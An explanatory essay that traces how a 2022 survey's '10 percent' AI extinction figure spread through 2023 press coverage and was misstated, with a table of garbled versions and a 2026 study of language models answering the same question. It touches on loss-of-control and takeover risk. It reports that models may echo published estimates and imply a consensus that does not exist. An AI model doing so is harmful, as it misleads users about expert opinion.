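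Her first reason is convincing and is enough for Klein's argument. The survey is much weaker as evidence about the risk itself. It shows that a large share of respondents know of no argument that makes them confident of safety, which is useful, but it gives almost no reason to think the chance is 10 percent rather than 1 or 30.

### Who paid for the survey

If the survey is mainly evidence of opinion, it matters who chose the questions. Weiss-Blatt traced AI Impacts' funding to organisations tied to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and preventing AI catastrophe is one of its main causes. MIRI handled the group's finances. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged up to $250,000 to rerun the 2016 survey but did not pay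 as planned because FTX went bankrupt. Weiss-Blatt also quoted Grace as saying that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity", and compared the group's research on AI safety to an anti-vaccine activist's research on vaccines.

Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She used much of what she raised for the survey to pay respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then reintroduce bias to satisfy a funder. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs are more varied than people think.

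There is no sign that anyone tampered with the results. AI Impacts published its questions and anonymised data, and Weiss-Blatt used that data to make her own counts. But Grace's argument about incentives misses the more ordinary way that funding shapes research. Even if nobody tries to please a donor, donors who care about extinction fund researchers who share that concern, and those researchers ask about it. The London team had other interests and asked an open-ended question, and the most common answers were about misuse, misinformation and jobs.

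## How the number spread and changed in the retelling

By late May 2023 AI Impacts had listed ten notable citations of its survey. Half were in the *New York Times*: Klein's column, his interview with the Vox writer Kelsey Piper, pieces by David Wallace-Wells and German Lopez, and a guest essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. *The Economist*, Vox, Politico and Bloomberg published four more. All nine date from 2023, so the general press mostly discovered the survey when it was several months old. AI Impacts chose the entries itself, so the list reflects the coverage it noticed, which may not be all there was.

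The results had circulated earlier among people who followed the subject. In 2022, two Vox articles on effective altruism linked to Grace's first post about them. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), published four days before Klein's column, charted every answer to the long-run outcome question and gave the median for the worst outcome as 5 percent, compared with the 10 percent in Klein's column.

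### A talk three days before the column

Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for its part in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. They presented *The A.I. Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin, 2023) to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. They told the audience that half of AI researchers saw a 10 percent or greater chance of humans going extinct from "our inability to control AI". Then they asked who would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of going down with everyone on it.

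Harris and Raskin developed their talk independently of Klein. Harris later recalled, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, that they had interviewed 100 leading people in AI in January 2023 and turned the results into a presentation. They also showed their slides to major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the podcast version, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). Some of the journalists who wrote about the survey that spring may therefore have heard the figure from them before reading it in the *Times*.

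Klein gave the median answer, 10 percent, while Harris and Raskin said that half of AI researchers gave that answer or a higher one. Both are legitimate ways to report a median, but "half of AI researchers" describes a whole profession, most of which AI Impacts never contacted. Harris and Raskin's version may have spread so well because it sounds more like a movement than a statistic.

### Versions from the spring of 2023

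Harris and Raskin used the figure in their *Times* guest essay with Harari on 24 March, which Fortune (2023) covered the same day. The essay, excerpted in *On the hazards of artificial intelligence* (2023), opens with the airplane comparison and then cites a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Around the same time, the two men appeared on television with the news anchor Lester Holt. In the transcript, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences, tech experts warn*, Holt describes the survey more carefully than his guests usually did, just before Raskin brings up the plane.

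The environmental writer Bill McKibben took up the subject in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, on the day the letter calling for a six-month pause began to circulate. He credits Klein with some of the most dedicated reporting on AI and summarizes what he learned from him. On 25 April, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the organisation behind the letter, the Future of Life Institute, published an opinion article in *Time*, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark 2023). He replaced the plane with an asteroid that half of all astronomers gave at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction.

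| Source | How it put the result | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and Raskin, talk, 9 March | Half of AI researchers give at least 10% to extinction from failure to control AI | Respondents become all researchers; permanent disempowerment drops out |
| Klein, 12 March | Median of 10%, with the question in full | Nothing in the report of the result; his next question narrows it to "wiping out humanity" |
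| *On the hazards of artificial intelligence*, 24 March | Half of over 700 people give at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems" | Only 162 people answered the question that produced this result, and it was about loss of control |
| *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences, tech experts warn*, March | Nearly half give at least 10% to "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction" | Nothing; this is the 48% from the long-run outcome question |
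| McKibben, late March | "Ten percent of them" think AI might extinguish the species | A probability becomes a share of people |
| Tegmark, 25 April | "Half of AI researchers" give at least 10% to human extinction | Respondents become all researchers; both disempowerment and loss of control drop out |

Besides getting the head count wrong, the *Times* essay makes a less obvious mistake. It omits the words about losing control, so its description fits the general extinction question. The median answer to that question was 5 percent, so fewer than half of the people who answered it can have said 10 percent or more. Tegmark's sentence has the same problem. He linked it to AI Impacts' results page, where the median answer to the question closest to his wording is half his figure.

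Everyone in the table could have used the version Holt did. The question about the long-run outcome was answered by 559 people, more than three times as many as answered the one about losing control, and 48 percent of them gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an extremely bad outcome. That supports "nearly half", which is barely weaker than "half". The same result appears, carefully worded, in the notes to a 2023 New York Times podcast on which Klein was the guest, with the phrase "nearly half of the respondents" and the survey's own term, "extremely bad".

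McKibben's mistake is the only one that makes researchers look less worried than they were. He wrote that a tenth of them thought AI might destroy humanity, which would presumably mean that nine-tenths thought it could not, but only a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance at all. He also described them as "the people inventing" these systems. Klein had placed the survey figure in the middle of a passage about Bay Area developers, and McKibben evidently took it to be about them.

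The airplane comparison spread further than any particular wording of the figure. On 1 May a radio host told listeners about a "new, harrowing study", by then nine months old, in which half of AI researchers gave extinction at least a 10 percent chance. The write-up, *Will AI make humans EXTINCT?* (2023), then asks whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a "more than" 10 percent chance of crashing. The comparison keeps the share of people separate from the probability they gave, whereas McKibben confused the two. But it is misleading about how much the researchers knew. Aircraft engineers can use test results and a long record of crashes to assess a plane that already exists, while the survey's respondents were guessing about machines that nobody had built, with no time frame specified.

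### What can be credited to Klein

Only a few documented links lead back to Klein's column. McKibben names Klein and repeats his question about why people who fear calamity build AI. According to a Spanish summary by Samuel Carmona, Wallace-Wells (2023) takes up the same question in *A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us* and answers that the experts' views have a streak of millenarianism, the old expectation that the world is about to end. The summary contains the same mistake as McKibben's piece, that 10 percent of experts expect AI to annihilate or displace humanity. Bownds (2023), in *Is the hype over A.I. justified?*, quoted Klein's column on his blog five days after it appeared, but he was mainly interested in its passages from Meghan O'Gieblyn.

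Harris and Raskin were using the most widely repeated version before Klein published, so it did not come from him. The video of their talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), cites AI Impacts directly and has more than 3.3 million views. Tegmark also cites AI Impacts directly and, like them, gives a share of researchers instead of a median. A later writer who says "half of researchers" and mentions a plane most likely drew on the talk or something based on it. Klein's influence is easier to see where a writer asks why the developers carry on.

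Klein kept the subject in front of a large audience. A week after the column, he recorded his commentary on AI for The New York Times, and on 21 March he interviewed Piper. They discussed whether to slow AI down, and the notes to the episode, The Ezra Klein Show's *Freaked Out?*, list the Grace essay he had quoted in his column among the works mentioned. By early April his listeners' questions were "overwhelmingly" about AI, according to The New York Times' *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023), although normally no single topic dominated. But GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, and hosts of other current affairs podcasts were probably getting the same questions.

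No one appears to have measured the column's influence. The talk, the column, the guest essay and the pause letter all came within about three weeks, so it is hard to tell from their order which caused what. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and TIME credits it with helping to bring AI safety into the public consciousness. The letter is at least as plausible a cause of that attention as anything Klein wrote.

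### The calls for corrections

Shortly after Tegmark's article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt called on the *Times* to correct the guest essay and on *Time* to correct Tegmark. In Techdirt she wrote that the claim about half of researchers was false and pointed out that Harris had used it in the talk, on his podcast, on NBC and in the *Times*. Harris had also tweeted a picture of a crashed plane with the message that half of researchers thought there was a 10 percent chance "EVERYONE DIES".

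Weiss-Blatt had a good case against *Time*, where Tegmark wrote "half of AI researchers" in one place and "half of all AI researchers" in another. The survey supports neither. The *Times* essay said "half of those surveyed", which is closer to the truth, and kept the words about disempowerment, but it was wrong about how many people had answered and what they had been asked. Weiss-Blatt's request was less precise than it could have been because she treated the two articles as making the same claim.

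The *Times* does not appear to have corrected Klein's essay, and both of Tegmark's sentences were still on *Time*'s website in the autumn of 2026 without a correction note. Other outlets had meanwhile copied the claim, including Futurism, which quoted Tegmark's sentence in full.

She argued that talk of extinction distracts from present problems such as deepfakes and bias, an objection Tegmark had already answered. He wrote that he wanted more attention paid to those problems too, but that keeping quiet about superintelligence because of them was like refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. His reply is reasonable if superintelligence is a real threat, which is the claim he had cited the survey to support.

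### From 10 percent to 5

In January 2024 AI Impacts published the results of its larger survey, with 2,778 respondents, and the number in the headlines fell by half. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is typical. The medians for the two extinction questions asked in both surveys were unchanged, at 5 and 10 percent, but headline writers had switched from one question to the other. A reader who remembered Klein's column could easily have mistaken this switch for a drop in researchers' concern over the previous year.

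Gizmodo also mixed up the two questions. Its opening sentence reports a 5 percent chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but 5 percent was the median for the general question. The median for the question about loss of control was 10 percent. Like Tegmark, the article also left out permanent disempowerment, which the general question included alongside extinction.

Some coverage was more careful. Piper (2024) wrote in her Vox newsletter that even the most respected machine learning researchers disagree and are "radically uncertain" about where things are going. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part, complained to Scientific American that almost any result from questions like these could support an alarming conclusion. His complaint has some support, since the 5 percent figure made headlines just as the 10 percent figure had.

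Sceptics have simplified too. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most. Writing for the team, Karanam contrasted years of warnings from AI "doomers" with the "very different story" they had found. Her team's survey and the one behind the 10 percent figure asked different things, so their results do not conflict.

### The same number in 2026

Klein has continued to interview people from this story. In May 2026 he interviewed Harari for *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*. He introduced cooperation, which his 2023 column had also called for, as the one major topic of Harari's books.

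The 10 percent figure returned to the news that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a post on X, accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

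Hubinger's statement is much stronger than the survey result, although the number is nearly the same. He was giving his own estimate of the chance of extinction alone, while the question Klein quoted also covered disempowerment. He also set a limit of ten years, and that question had none. He belongs to the group Klein was writing about in 2023, people who build advanced AI and fear it.

Axios reported an online panic as millions of people "discovered" that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of extinction. Klein had told readers of the *Times* about such estimates three and a half years earlier. The Axios article explained that inside a lab a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. It repeated the plane comparison but did not mention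 the survey. Instead it quoted individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

In November the number appeared in the output of AI systems. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 survey, word for word, and ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. At default settings the median estimate was 10 percent, and 90 percent of the models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The researchers who answered the same question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

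The models converged on the 10 percent figure that Klein made famous, whereas people asked the same question had given half that. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements. He found that 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters, and he thinks the answers probably reflect both published estimates in the training data and choices that developers made in aligning the models. A chatbot asked for a second opinion on the 10 percent figure may therefore just repeat it. Kauk warns that AI systems may give the impression of a consensus about the risk when there is none among humans.

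Copying may not be the whole explanation. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 percent at the cheapest end of the price range to 13.2 percent at the most expensive. Kauk's prompt also differed from the survey in a way that could matter. It asked for the most likely cause of a catastrophe and listed four options, including the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. People who answered the survey's general question saw no such list, and in the 2023 survey the words about control had raised the average answer by about three percentage points. Running the prompt again without the list would show whether the list has a similar effect on the models. Kauk suggests testing how much the models' answers depend on published estimates by withholding those estimates from a model's training and then asking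 it the same question.
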